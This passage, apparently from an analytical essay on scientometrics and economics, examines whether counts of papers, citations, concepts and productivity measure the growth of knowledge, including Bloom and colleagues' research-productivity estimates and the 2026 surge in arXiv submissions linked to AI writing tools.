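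Some researchers doubt that the index measures innovation at all. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that users of the index offer no theory of why authors cite, and argues that scores for whole countries make it very unlikely that the index captures changes of paradigm. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that 74% of the citations that count as disruptive are isolated, meaning that the citing paper cites neither the cited paper's references nor any other work that cites that paper. Authors often cite software or laboratory methods this way, and these citations raise the disruption score even if the software or method did not overturn earlier work.

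By Fang and Evans's measures, the average share of a paper's citations that treat it as a foundation for further work fell from 5.9% in 1950 to 2.5% in 1990. The share of isolated citations rose from 22% in 1991 to 38% in 2024. They conclude that innovation has moved from within disciplines to the exchange of tools and results between them. Their foundation measure identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index does, which supports their distinction. Citation patterns cannot show whether the exchange between disciplines makes up for the decline in foundational citations.

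### Major results and new concepts

In the 1970s, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher separated results by importance. He proposed that the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of the total number of results, while the number in each lesser grade grows with a power of the total, such as its square root. Each doubling of the literature would then add the same number of first-rate results, so if the literature doubles every 17 years, they arrive at a steady rate. If yearly output stopped growing, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and first-rate results would arrive more and more slowly.

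For very good work, the doubling times in the *New York Review of Books* article on Price would imply a power of up to 0.75 (15 years divided by 20). Rescher's law for first-rate results is harder to test because somebody has to decide which results qualify. If historians name the ten greatest discoveries of each decade, the total grows by ten per decade, whatever scientists achieve. Counting annual prizes has the same defect. A fair test would apply one standard to the whole period, though it could undercount recent discoveries because their importance may not yet be apparent.

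Researchers can now use language models to count concepts in the full text of papers. In *AstroMLab 5*, Ting, Accomazzi and colleagues (2025) processed 408,590 astrophysics papers posted on arXiv between 1992 and July 2025. The models summarised each paper and extracted about ten concepts from it, and a clustering program merged similar concepts into a vocabulary of 9,999. A concept counts as new in the year when it has first appeared in at least five papers.

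By this definition, only 190 concepts emerged between 2015 and 2025, many of them machine-learning methods. Taken literally, this means the number of concepts in astrophysics would take nearly four centuries to double.

Ting and colleagues warn against reading the decline in new concepts as a decline in innovation. They set the program to form 10,000 clusters, after trying 3,000 and 30,000 as well, so the cumulative curve had to end at about 10,000. Half of the concepts appear in at least 223 papers, and the program may have merged a recent idea with only a few dozen papers into an older concept. The early years have the opposite bias, because ideas that were already decades old counted as new when astronomers began to use arXiv. A change in arXiv's cross-listing rules caused another peak in 2007 by bringing in papers on string theory and related subjects. The early and late biases would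 flatten the curve even if astronomers had introduced new concepts at a constant rate.

### The problem of units

Whether knowledge grows linearly or exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it, so better data would not settle the question. Suppose a measure of knowledge stands at 10, 20 and 30 in successive decades, which is linear growth. If an analyst instead reports 2 to the power of each value, the figures are about a thousand, a million and a billion, and the growth is exponential. Both versions rank the decades in the same order, and either can be calculated from the other.

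KQI illustrates the problem because its unit, the bit, is already logarithmic. Each additional bit doubles the number of items a code can distinguish, so if the index rises by one bit a year, 2^KQI doubles every year. Kang and colleagues could have reported the same data as exponential growth by using 2^KQI, and nothing in the citation network shows which version measures knowledge.

Some findings, such as a rise, a fall or a standstill, hold on any scale that ranks the years in the same order. These include the contraction in medicine and the steady breadth of physics during the war, whatever their causes. Whether growth is slowing can depend on the scale, because a quantity that grows by the same amount each year has a falling percentage growth rate.

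We can say whether growth is linear or exponential once we tie the scale to an effect. Suppose that clockmakers reduce the error of a ship's clock tenfold every 20 years. The number of correct digits in its reading rises linearly. But a navigator who uses the clock to calculate longitude misses the harbour by a distance proportional to the error, so that distance shrinks exponentially. The distance is the right measure for predicting how many ships will reach port.

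Economists usually measure ideas by their effect on production. The total number of discoveries can then grow linearly while their effect grows exponentially. If scientists make 100 useful discoveries every year and each raises productivity by 0.02%, productivity grows by about 2% a year. If each discovery instead adds a fixed amount to output per worker, the same 100 discoveries a year produce only linear growth. Counts of phrases, citations or concepts cannot distinguish these cases because they don't measure what a discovery allows people to do.

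## Research effort compared with research results

Economists can test the self-driven reading by measuring inputs and results separately. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for individual products, for firms and for the whole US economy. (Jones is Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous model.) They divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

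Research productivity is the percentage by which one researcher's work increases knowledge in a year. If growth were fully self-driven, a researcher would add the same percentage however much people already knew, so research productivity would stay constant.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, whether the money pays for salaries or laboratory equipment. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use national spending on intellectual property products and the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree.

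### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth in chip density

Between 1971 and 2014, the density of computer chips doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the number of effective researchers needed to maintain this rate rose more than 18-fold.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip density per year | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
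| Growth per unit of research effort | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity fell by about 94%, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The industry had to keep doubling its research effort for density to stay on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Someone who saw only the density figures would miss that growing effort and might conclude that chip technology drives itself.

The semi-endogenous equation gives a rough estimate of how density would have grown without the extra researchers. Density grew about three-million-fold while effort grew 18-fold, which implies that b, the exponent on existing knowledge, is about 0.8. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,100-fold instead, and by 2014 it would have taken almost eight years to double.

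This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If rival companies duplicate one another's research, so that it takes four times as many researchers to double the useful work, b is about 0.9 and density grows about 10,000-fold with a fixed workforce. In the extreme case, the additional researchers would have contributed nothing, and density would have grown just as fast without them. The data cannot exclude this, but it would mean that competing companies wasted most of their research budgets for four decades.

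### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Chips are the most favourable case for self-driven growth, because the results grew much more than the effort. In the other cases, Bloom and colleagues found large increases in effort but much smaller gains in results. The halving times in the table follow from the annual rates.

| Result measured | Period | Increase in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year | Halving time (years) |
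|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | 1969–2009 | 3-fold to 25-fold | about 5% | 14 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% | 20 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2010s | 23-fold | 5.1% | 14 |

Estimates for crops vary widely depending on the crop and on which research counts. A narrow measure includes only work on better seeds, while a broader one adds research on protecting crops from pests and weeds. By the broader measure, research productivity for cotton did not fall.

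Bloom and colleagues also measured the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease. For cancer as a whole, the years saved per scientific publication hardly declined, but the years saved per clinical trial fell steeply. Publications are a doubtful measure of research effort because they are also a product of research. Death rates also depend on things other than research, such as smoking.

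For the whole economy, the estimated fall in research productivity is 41-fold. Effort rose 23-fold, so the growth rate itself fell by almost half.

### Wages and the ability of researchers

Dividing by wages affects these results but does not necessarily exaggerate the decline. Graduates' wages have risen faster than prices over the long run, so adjusting research budgets for general inflation instead would make measured effort grow faster and measured research productivity fall more steeply. Budgets also pay for equipment, so when computers become cheaper relative to people, a budget that could hire the same number of researchers buys more real input than before. This matters most in fields that spend heavily on computing, such as AI research.

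The wage adjustment can also overstate research effort. Suppose a company needs twice as many people for the same work because each is half as able, and it pays each half as much. Its spending is unchanged, but if average graduate wages have also halved, the formula gives twice the effort. Research productivity then appears to fall because the researchers are less able, even though ideas are no harder to find.

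*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the labour force in research roughly tripled in that time. If the most able candidates choose research first, an expansion brings in people who are less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline to the growth of college education, because graduates now include more people who would previously not have gone to college. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly offset the decline in average ability.

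Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. In a survey of graduates, people who left research for other work earned less than researchers who stayed, while people who moved into research earned more than graduates who stayed in other work. If the people who switch are close to the borderline between the two careers, the borderline researcher is less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu also cite more direct evidence from Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially after a policy change in 2002 expanded enrolment.

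But the survey covers only 1992 to 2017. For the earlier decades, Ekerdt and Wu rely on census data and the growing spread of earnings. That spread could also have grown because employers changed how they reward the same abilities, so the 49% figure is less certain than the direction of the change.

Even at face value, a 49% fall in researchers' ability over 57 years explains only part of the decline in research productivity. It works out to about 1.2% a year, while Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the economy fell by 5.1% a year over a longer period. If the ability of chip researchers had also halved, 18 times as many of them would still amount to nine times the effort.

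The correction matters more for forecasts. Ekerdt and Wu distinguish two kinds of diminishing returns. Permanent ones come from the growing stock of ideas, while transitional ones end when the share of people in research stops rising. Earlier estimates treated the whole decline as permanent. Separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high and adds 0.5 percentage points a year in a simple model. This implies an increase from about 0.6% to 1.1%. But as in any semi-endogenous model, growth still falls towards zero if the labour force stops growing.

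### New products and patents

Research productivity can fall in the whole economy without falling for any single product if additional researchers work on additional products, as in the product-line models. Bloom and colleagues studied chips and crops partly to test this explanation and found that research productivity fell within individual products as well.

Studying only established technologies such as chips and corn leaves another gap, because results may come more easily in fields too new to have a forty-year record. In a series of S-curves, research productivity can decline within each technology and recover whenever a new one takes over. A study of established products would miss those recoveries.

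The figures for the whole economy should include those recoveries, as far as official statistics capture the value of new products. The statistics probably miss some of that value, but for research productivity to have remained constant since the 1930s, true current growth would have to be 41 times the measured rate. Measured productivity growth is about 1% a year, so true growth would have to be around 40%.

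*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that American firms' average number of patents per unit of research input is increasing. The relationship between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker was positive and fairly steady, but the average growth of firms after accounting for patents declined. On this evidence, research is as effective as it was four decades ago, and the slowdown has another cause.

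Patent counts may be rising only because firms now split an invention across more patents. If so, each patent should contribute less to productivity growth. But the relationship between patents and productivity growth has been steady, so splitting is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose 40 researchers each produce one idea a year. When the stock is 1,000 ideas, they increase it by 4% a year, and when it is 2,000, by 2%. Ideas per researcher have not changed, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has halved. If growth were purely input-driven, one would expect ideas per researcher to stay constant. The increase that Fort and colleagues report could come partly from existing knowledge helping researchers, though better equipment could have the same effect.

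### Whether percentage growth is the right baseline

The conclusion in the last example depends heavily on measuring results in percentages. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on an earlier version of the work by Bloom and colleagues, accepts that ideas become harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark.

For chips, output per researcher rose when measured by the number of components added, but fell sharply when measured by percentage growth. The yearly increase in components per chip was about three million times as large in 2014 as in 1971, and there were 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore added about 160,000 times as many components.

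For the other cases, the choice makes little difference. Crop yields roughly doubled, so even at a constant percentage rate, the yearly gain in bushels per acre would only have doubled, which is still less than the increase in research effort. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues divided the number of newly approved drugs by the number of effective researchers, so the figures do not use percentages.

Percentages are also the right measure for testing self-driven exponential growth, because exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate. If a constant number of researchers cannot sustain that rate, existing knowledge alone does not sustain exponential growth, though it may still make each researcher better at adding components.

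### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) goes further and argues that productivity does not grow exponentially. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive. Economists calculate TFP by subtracting the contributions of additional labour and capital from economic growth.

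Philippon compares two models, where A is TFP and t is the number of years:

exponential: A(t) = A₀(1 + g)^t

additive: A(t) = A₀ + ct

In the additive model, TFP rises by the same amount every year. Philippon finds that if US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it rises by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth in 1947, but only about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when TFP had doubled. In this model, the falling percentage rate doesn't mean that productivity growth has slowed, because the yearly additions have stayed the same.

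He tests both models by fitting them to US data from 1947 to 1983 and using them to predict 1984 to 2019. Both fit the earlier period about equally well, but the additive model predicts the later one much better. Based on the reported increments, TFP rises from 1 in 1947 to 1.88 in 1983. Adding the same amount each year for 36 more years gives 2.76 in 2019, while an exponential curve through the first two values gives 3.54.

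Philippon repeats the test on US data from 1890 to 2019, updating the estimated trend every year and forecasting ten or twenty years ahead. The typical ten-year error is 8.6% of average TFP for the additive model and 10.7% for the exponential one. At twenty years, the errors are 14.5% and 20.9%. The additive model also does better in all 23 countries he examines, where the exponential model's ten-year errors are 30% to 60% higher.

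Income can still grow by increasing amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, which raise output further. Under Philippon's assumptions, long-run output per hour is proportional to TFP raised to the power of about 1.43, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. The percentage growth of output per hour still falls towards zero.

### Replies and later tests

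Some of the linear model's advantage may come from how the models treat random shocks. A participant in the online forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* refers to a critique that reached this conclusion and found that exponential models do better over longer periods. Philippon's data show how this could happen. The typical size of yearly changes in US TFP was similar before and after the Second World War in absolute terms, but fell from 4.9% to 1.5% in percentage terms. A statistical test that assumes shocks of a constant percentage size would penalise the exponential model for this, even if its trend were correct.

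That does not explain the failed forecast for 1984 to 2019, but a one-time slowdown might. Productivity grew unusually fast in many countries after the war and more slowly from the 1970s. If growth was exponential in both periods but at a lower rate in the second, any forecast based mainly on the first would be too high. The other 22 countries are not 22 independent tests, because many of them had the same boom and slowdown.

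The additive model also needs breaks, because extending it back from 1947 at 0.0245 a year would put US TFP at zero in 1906. Philippon finds that the yearly additions became larger around 1930, which he connects with the widespread use of electricity. For earlier centuries he uses British income per person, and finds breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. Over several centuries, growth therefore accelerated in steps, which together can look exponential. A forecaster who uses the additive model has to assume no such break will occur during the forecast period.

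In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, David López-Salido and Philippon return to the question using a Bayesian method, which gives each model a starting probability and revises it as data come in. The method selects the additive model even when that model starts with a low probability. They also find that professional forecasts fit the additive model better, but forecasts are weaker evidence of how productivity actually grows, since forecasters may have lowered their expectations after years of disappointing growth.

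In the abstract of their February draft, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence "across countries and time periods". In the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", and describe data from other countries as consistent with the model.

The evidence would count against the self-driven reading even if growth were additive. If TFP has risen by equal amounts each year since the 1930s while research effort has increased 23-fold, the amount added per effective researcher has fallen 23-fold. That is less than the 41-fold fall found when growth is measured in percentages, but still very large. Philippon himself concludes that past improvements help later research less than economists had assumed.

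### How much growth could still be self-driven

The chip estimates of b are well above zero, which is consistent with knowledge building on itself to a considerable degree. The estimate of about −2 for the whole US economy suggests the opposite, but it is based on TFP. TFP also reflects regulation, education and how well firms are run, so it measures technology less directly than chip density does.

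The loop between chip sales and chip research may also have funded the extra effort. Each doubling of density required about 14% more effective researchers than the one before. If each doubling raises the industry's revenue relative to wages by at least 14%, a constant share of revenue can pay for the next one.

The same loop is much harder to sustain in a whole economy. With b at −2, an economy needs about eight times as many effective researchers to keep growth from slowing as productivity doubles. Higher incomes increase research budgets but also raise researchers' wages. If research receives a constant share of income and wages rise in line with income per worker, the number of effective researchers grows only as fast as the workforce. A single industry can expand its research faster than that by hiring people from other industries, which a whole economy can't do.

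## What happened to output when AI made papers and code cheaper to produce

Since late 2022, large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and computer code, have greatly reduced the work needed to produce papers and programs. This provides a natural test of whether the number of papers tracks knowledge or just how easy papers are to produce. If it tracks knowledge, it should rise only as much as research itself speeds up, but otherwise it could rise faster, even when scientists discover no more than before.

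Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. Monthly submissions therefore grew about 9.6% a year, doubling roughly every seven and a half years. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

Other preprint servers have grown too. According to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), the journal *Nature* estimates that the most popular servers will receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026. That is 25% more than the year before and about twice as many as in 2022, although a paper posted on two servers counts twice.

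### A break in early 2026

To find out when arXiv's growth changed, Contaldi fitted an equation to the logarithm of the monthly count:

ln N = a + bt + Σ cⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ) + month effect + weekday effect

N is the number of submissions in a month, t is time in years and b is the initial growth rate. Each τⱼ is the date of a structural break, and cⱼ is the change in the growth rate at that date. The last two terms adjust for the academic year and the number of working days in each month. Contaldi used data from January 2010 onwards and included two breaks for the rise and fall in submissions during the pandemic. He then tried every month as the date of a further break and used the same kind of score as Bornmann and colleagues to compare the results.

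The best version has two further breaks. One falls in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November, and Contaldi cannot separate it from the recovery after the pandemic. The other falls between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after AI companies released models that can work through long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running analysis code. This break remains when he leaves out the record month of September 2026. Adding a third break anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 makes the score worse.

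Contaldi also compared fields. For each one, he fitted a trend to submissions from January 2022 to November 2025 and measured how far submissions exceeded it from December 2025 to September 2026. The last two columns of the table compare January to September with the same months a year earlier. All groups except computer science exclude papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Trend per year, 2022–2025 | Gap from trend since December 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
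|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% | +26.5% | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | +26.1% | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | +17.7% | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | +12.3% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | +8.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | 19.7% | −3.4% |
| All papers without a computer science listing | 8.1% | +17.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
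| Computer science | 24.2% | +5.5% | 23.9% | 33.0% |

Until late 2025, fields outside computer science grew at about their historical rate, even though many scientists already used chatbots. Mathematics then changed most, rising from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Submissions rose 2.9-fold in differential geometry but only 1.6-fold in numerical analysis and in optimisation, the most computational branches.

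Particle physics allows a closer comparison, because theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding. Growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. But both groups' output was about 15% above trend, although the experimental series is small and noisy.

Contaldi's AI agent did the analysis and drafted the paper in about 3.75 hours, and he estimates that conventional methods would have taken at least a working week. If every scientist saved that much time and spent it on more papers, output would have grown about tenfold. It grew by about half in the year to September 2026, so either few scientists work this way or something other than analysis and writing time limits their output.

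Contaldi knows of no other cause for the break, but an unrelated change in theoretical fields in early 2026 would produce the same timing and pattern across fields. In a survey that ran to February 2026, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding tool and economists and social scientists the most likely, which fits poorly with his explanation. He infers that the tools' ability to do a field's core work matters more than the uptake of one product. The survey also came too early to settle the point, since yearly growth in mathematics was still near 15% in February, then reached 46% in July and 108% in September.

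A change in arXiv's rules also weakens the comparison with computer science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) reports that arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in that field in October 2025, and it classifies 15.8% of papers in arXiv's AI category as belonging to these types. Contaldi found that AI papers ran 4.9% below their trend after November 2025. If the new rule had removed every review and position paper, the remaining papers would have been about 13% above trend. That is an upper limit, because arXiv still accepts reviews that have passed peer review, but the count may miss part of a surge in AI research. The rule does not affect the figures for mathematics.

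A count of new papers can be wrong if it uses the wrong date. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) found 1,137 papers in theoretical particle physics for January 2026, up 73% from 659 a year earlier. A reader then pointed out that his search might have dated papers by their latest revision, which inflates recent months because old papers are counted in the month they were last revised. By original submission date, the numbers were 617 and 544, an increase of 13%. Contaldi counted by submission date.

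The growth of the literature cannot explain the break in the trend, whatever the additional papers are worth. Under Price's rule, monthly output doubles only when the stock of papers does, and the stock of mathematics papers did not double in a year. A new input, such as cheap labour from AI tools, can double output almost at once. Because these tools come from earlier research and developers train them on existing texts, research and AI together could still drive their own growth, but a count of papers cannot show how strong that effect is.

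### Who wrote the additional papers

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap and says AI has put in doubt the practical limit that used to exist on how fast people could write papers. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

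Contaldi's figures suggest that prolific authors contributed little to the growth in mathematics. He split the increase between September 2025 and September 2026 into three factors, whose logarithms add up to the total:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

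Smaller teams add to growth because the same number of authors can produce more papers. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, still a tiny fraction of all authors. Dietterich and Contaldi can both be right, since a few people can take up much of the moderators' time without adding much to the total number of papers.

The 67% could include growth from existing mathematicians publishing more often, so it does not show that newcomers wrote two-thirds of the additional papers. Most mathematicians post nothing in a given month, so when the same people publish more often, the monthly number of distinct authors also rises. Suppose 100,000 mathematicians each post one paper a year on average, at random times. About 8,000 of them post in any given month. If they all double their output, about 15,400 do, and 94% of the growth is attributed to additional authors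 under Contaldi's method, although nobody has joined the field. Counting distinct authors over a whole year would give a better estimate.

The clearest change is a shift toward single-author papers. Between January–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, single-author papers increased by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics, compared with 33% and 13% for papers with several authors. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% even though total output fell. Contaldi found no such shift in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements. Researchers may be using AI for work they once shared with students or colleagues, but arXiv does not record authors' career stages.

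The limit has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 52% more than in October 2025. September's count was 51% higher than a year earlier, based on figures in RMF24's Polish news report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. The limit may still have had some effect, because growth in mathematics submissions had been accelerating sharply in the two months before it took effect.

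A large effect was unlikely. Only 23.5% of mathematics papers in September had an author with three or more papers that month, and those authors could still have submitted two each. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can take turns uploading.

### Whether users of AI write more papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens when a scientist starts using AI, which monthly totals cannot show. They used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and built a detector from differences in word frequency between human-written abstracts and LLM rewrites of them. An author counts as an adopter from the first month the detector flags one of their abstracts.

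After that month, adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences), compared with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. The increase ranged from 24% to 89% across groups of authors. It was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which makes sense if LLMs mainly save the effort of writing in a foreign language. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they cannot establish a causal effect.

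Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that the method of dating adoption creates an increase by itself. Suppose the detector flags 20% of papers completely at random. An author is more likely to escape without a flag in a month with few papers, and under a standard model of random variation, months without flags contain 20% fewer papers than the author's average. The month before the first flag is always such a month. When output then returns to normal, it looks like a rise of 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25). In general, if p is the share of flagged papers, the false effect on a logarithmic scale is

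−ln(1 − p)

They simulated 100,000 authors whose underlying productivity never changed, and repeated this 1,000 times. The method reported a statistically significant increase in 99.8% of cases. They also reconstructed the original arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with flags that have nothing to do with AI:

| What triggers a flag | Apparent increase in output |
|---|---|
| The LLM detector | 43% |
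| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| Random choice | 35% |
| The LLM detector, applied to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT | 12% |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the artefact exists but dispute its size. Productive authors are more likely to receive a flag, whether real or random, so random flags partly pick out real adopters. The artefact also depends on how often the detector flags papers, so the researchers made the random flags as frequent as the real ones. The estimate for real flags was still higher, by about 13% or 20% depending on the detector's threshold.

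They then avoided the problem by measuring adoption and output in different years. Authors with flagged abstracts in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The same procedure on data from before ChatGPT showed an increase of about zero. A cautious comparison that includes future adopters in the control group showed a 7% increase.

The reply makes it unlikely that the whole increase is an artefact, but suggests that the original 36% for arXiv was too high. A range of 7% to 25% is easier to defend. The upper part of the range has no control group from the same years, and the test on earlier data covers the pandemic, when submissions rose above their trend and then fell back. None of the estimates rules out that people adopt AI when they already have more to write.

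An effect of this size could easily have gone unnoticed in arXiv's totals before late 2025. If a tenth of authors used LLMs and wrote 20% more, total output would rise by 2%, but monthly counts typically differ from Contaldi's long-run trend by about 5%.

### How much of the literature AI writes

Elazar and Antoniak estimated the share of LLM-written papers on arXiv with a detector based on word frequencies and a commercial detector, Pangram. The table gives their results for computer science, and its "reviews" category includes surveys and position papers.

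| Type of paper and detector | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word frequencies | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, word frequencies | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other papers, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The detectors agree that the share of AI-written text rose steeply, but they disagree on its size. The word-frequency method flagged 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write them, so Elazar and Antoniak subtracted this error from the later estimates. Although the rate was higher among reviews, Elazar and Antoniak estimate that LLMs wrote almost six times as many other papers as reviews. ArXiv's ban on unpublished reviews therefore did not affect most of the AI-written text in computer science.

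These shares are a poor measure of how many additional papers AI produced. The main analysis covered only titles and abstracts, so a paper that reports two years of experiments but has an LLM-written abstract counts the same as one generated entirely by an LLM. The share also rose in mathematics and physics between 2023 and 2025, while the number of papers outside computer science stayed on trend.

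Writing by AI leaves much of the growth in computer science papers unexplained, even if we assume that nobody would have written any of the flagged papers without AI. Contaldi estimates that papers in the field grew by 24% a year. If we remove the flagged share for non-review papers in 2023 and 2025, the rest still grew by 10% to 15% a year. More research on AI must account for that remaining growth.

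### Measuring software at several stages

Software has an advantage over papers as a test because several stages between writing and use leave records. Analysts can count code changes, releases (versions published for others to use) and downloads. They might find, for example, that AI tools tripled the number of code changes but raised the number of releases by only 50%, while downloads stayed the same.

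Programmers would then be making twice as many changes for each release (3/1.5 = 2). They might be building larger or better programs, or writing code that adds little. Testing and deciding what to build might also take as long as before, which would limit how much faster coding could speed up releases. The counts alone would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, but an analyst who counted code changes would report far faster progress than one who counted finished products.

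Downloads come closest to measuring value, but flat downloads would not prove that the additional software was useless. People have only so much time to try new programs, so a good new program may take users from an old one without raising total downloads.

### Looser counts or faster research

The jump in papers could mean that each paper now contains less, so the number of papers no longer tracks the growth of knowledge. It could also mean that research itself has sped up, as Avasthi (2026) argues in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*. She writes that with AI tools, automated laboratories or analyses that run overnight, a scientist can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, while people still choose the questions and judge the results. She objects that arXiv's limit makes the pace of the scientific record depend on how much time moderators have.

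Output rose most in fields where researchers can complete a project at a desk and least in those where they need telescopes or laboratories. This pattern fits her argument, but it fits looser counts equally well, because theoretical fields are also the ones in which someone can produce a plausible paper without collecting data.

Reports from moderators suggest that at least some papers now add to the count without adding much knowledge. According to The Insider, moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and studies that authors have split into several parts. arXiv suspends authors for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). That rule catches references to papers that do not exist, but not a correct paper with nothing new in it. As with paper mills, a small number of cases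 would not affect the total much, and nobody has measured how common trivial papers have become.

In mathematics, a paper can be correct and still add little understanding. RMF24 reports that the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss cited a paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but read like a makeshift draft. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that AI sometimes explains its results very badly, and that he can no longer look through all the new papers each day without AI tools. A badly explained paper can still add to the count of solved problems, but it helps later research much less if other mathematicians cannot learn the method from it.

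Good writing has also become a less reliable sign of good research. In the 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, complex language was associated with a higher chance of appearing in a journal or conference among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Editors can therefore no longer use polished prose to pick out promising work, though this does not show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average.

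A count of verified theorems would be a stricter test. Mathematicians can translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. This excludes false results but not trivial ones, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. To exclude trivial results, one could count how many problems mathematicians solve each year from a list of open problems drawn up before 2025. If research has sped up, the yearly count should now be higher than before, whereas more minor papers would not change it.

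A single total for output could mislead. In *AI #196*, a newsletter about AI, thezvi says that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI model Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If that is right, the proof adds one to a count of theorems, the same as a minor lemma would. According to the newsletter, Anthropic also used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which would have reduced a count of verified lines by 99.6% without any loss of knowledge.

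Later use is a broader test, but citations alone are not enough to measure it. If scientists publish twice as many papers and each still lists 30 references, citations double even if nobody reads the cited work. Use outside the new papers, such as engineers applying a method or experimenters confirming a prediction, would be better evidence. Such use takes years to appear, so researchers would have to compare papers of the same age.

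Peer review provides earlier but less reliable evidence. 72news.ru reports that the neurobiologist Ruslan Rust and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their published versions and found substantial changes to the main conclusions in only 10%. However, they looked only at abstracts, and only at preprints that journals had accepted. The share of all preprints that journals accept would be more informative, but it could fall because there are too few reviewers, even if the papers are as good as before.

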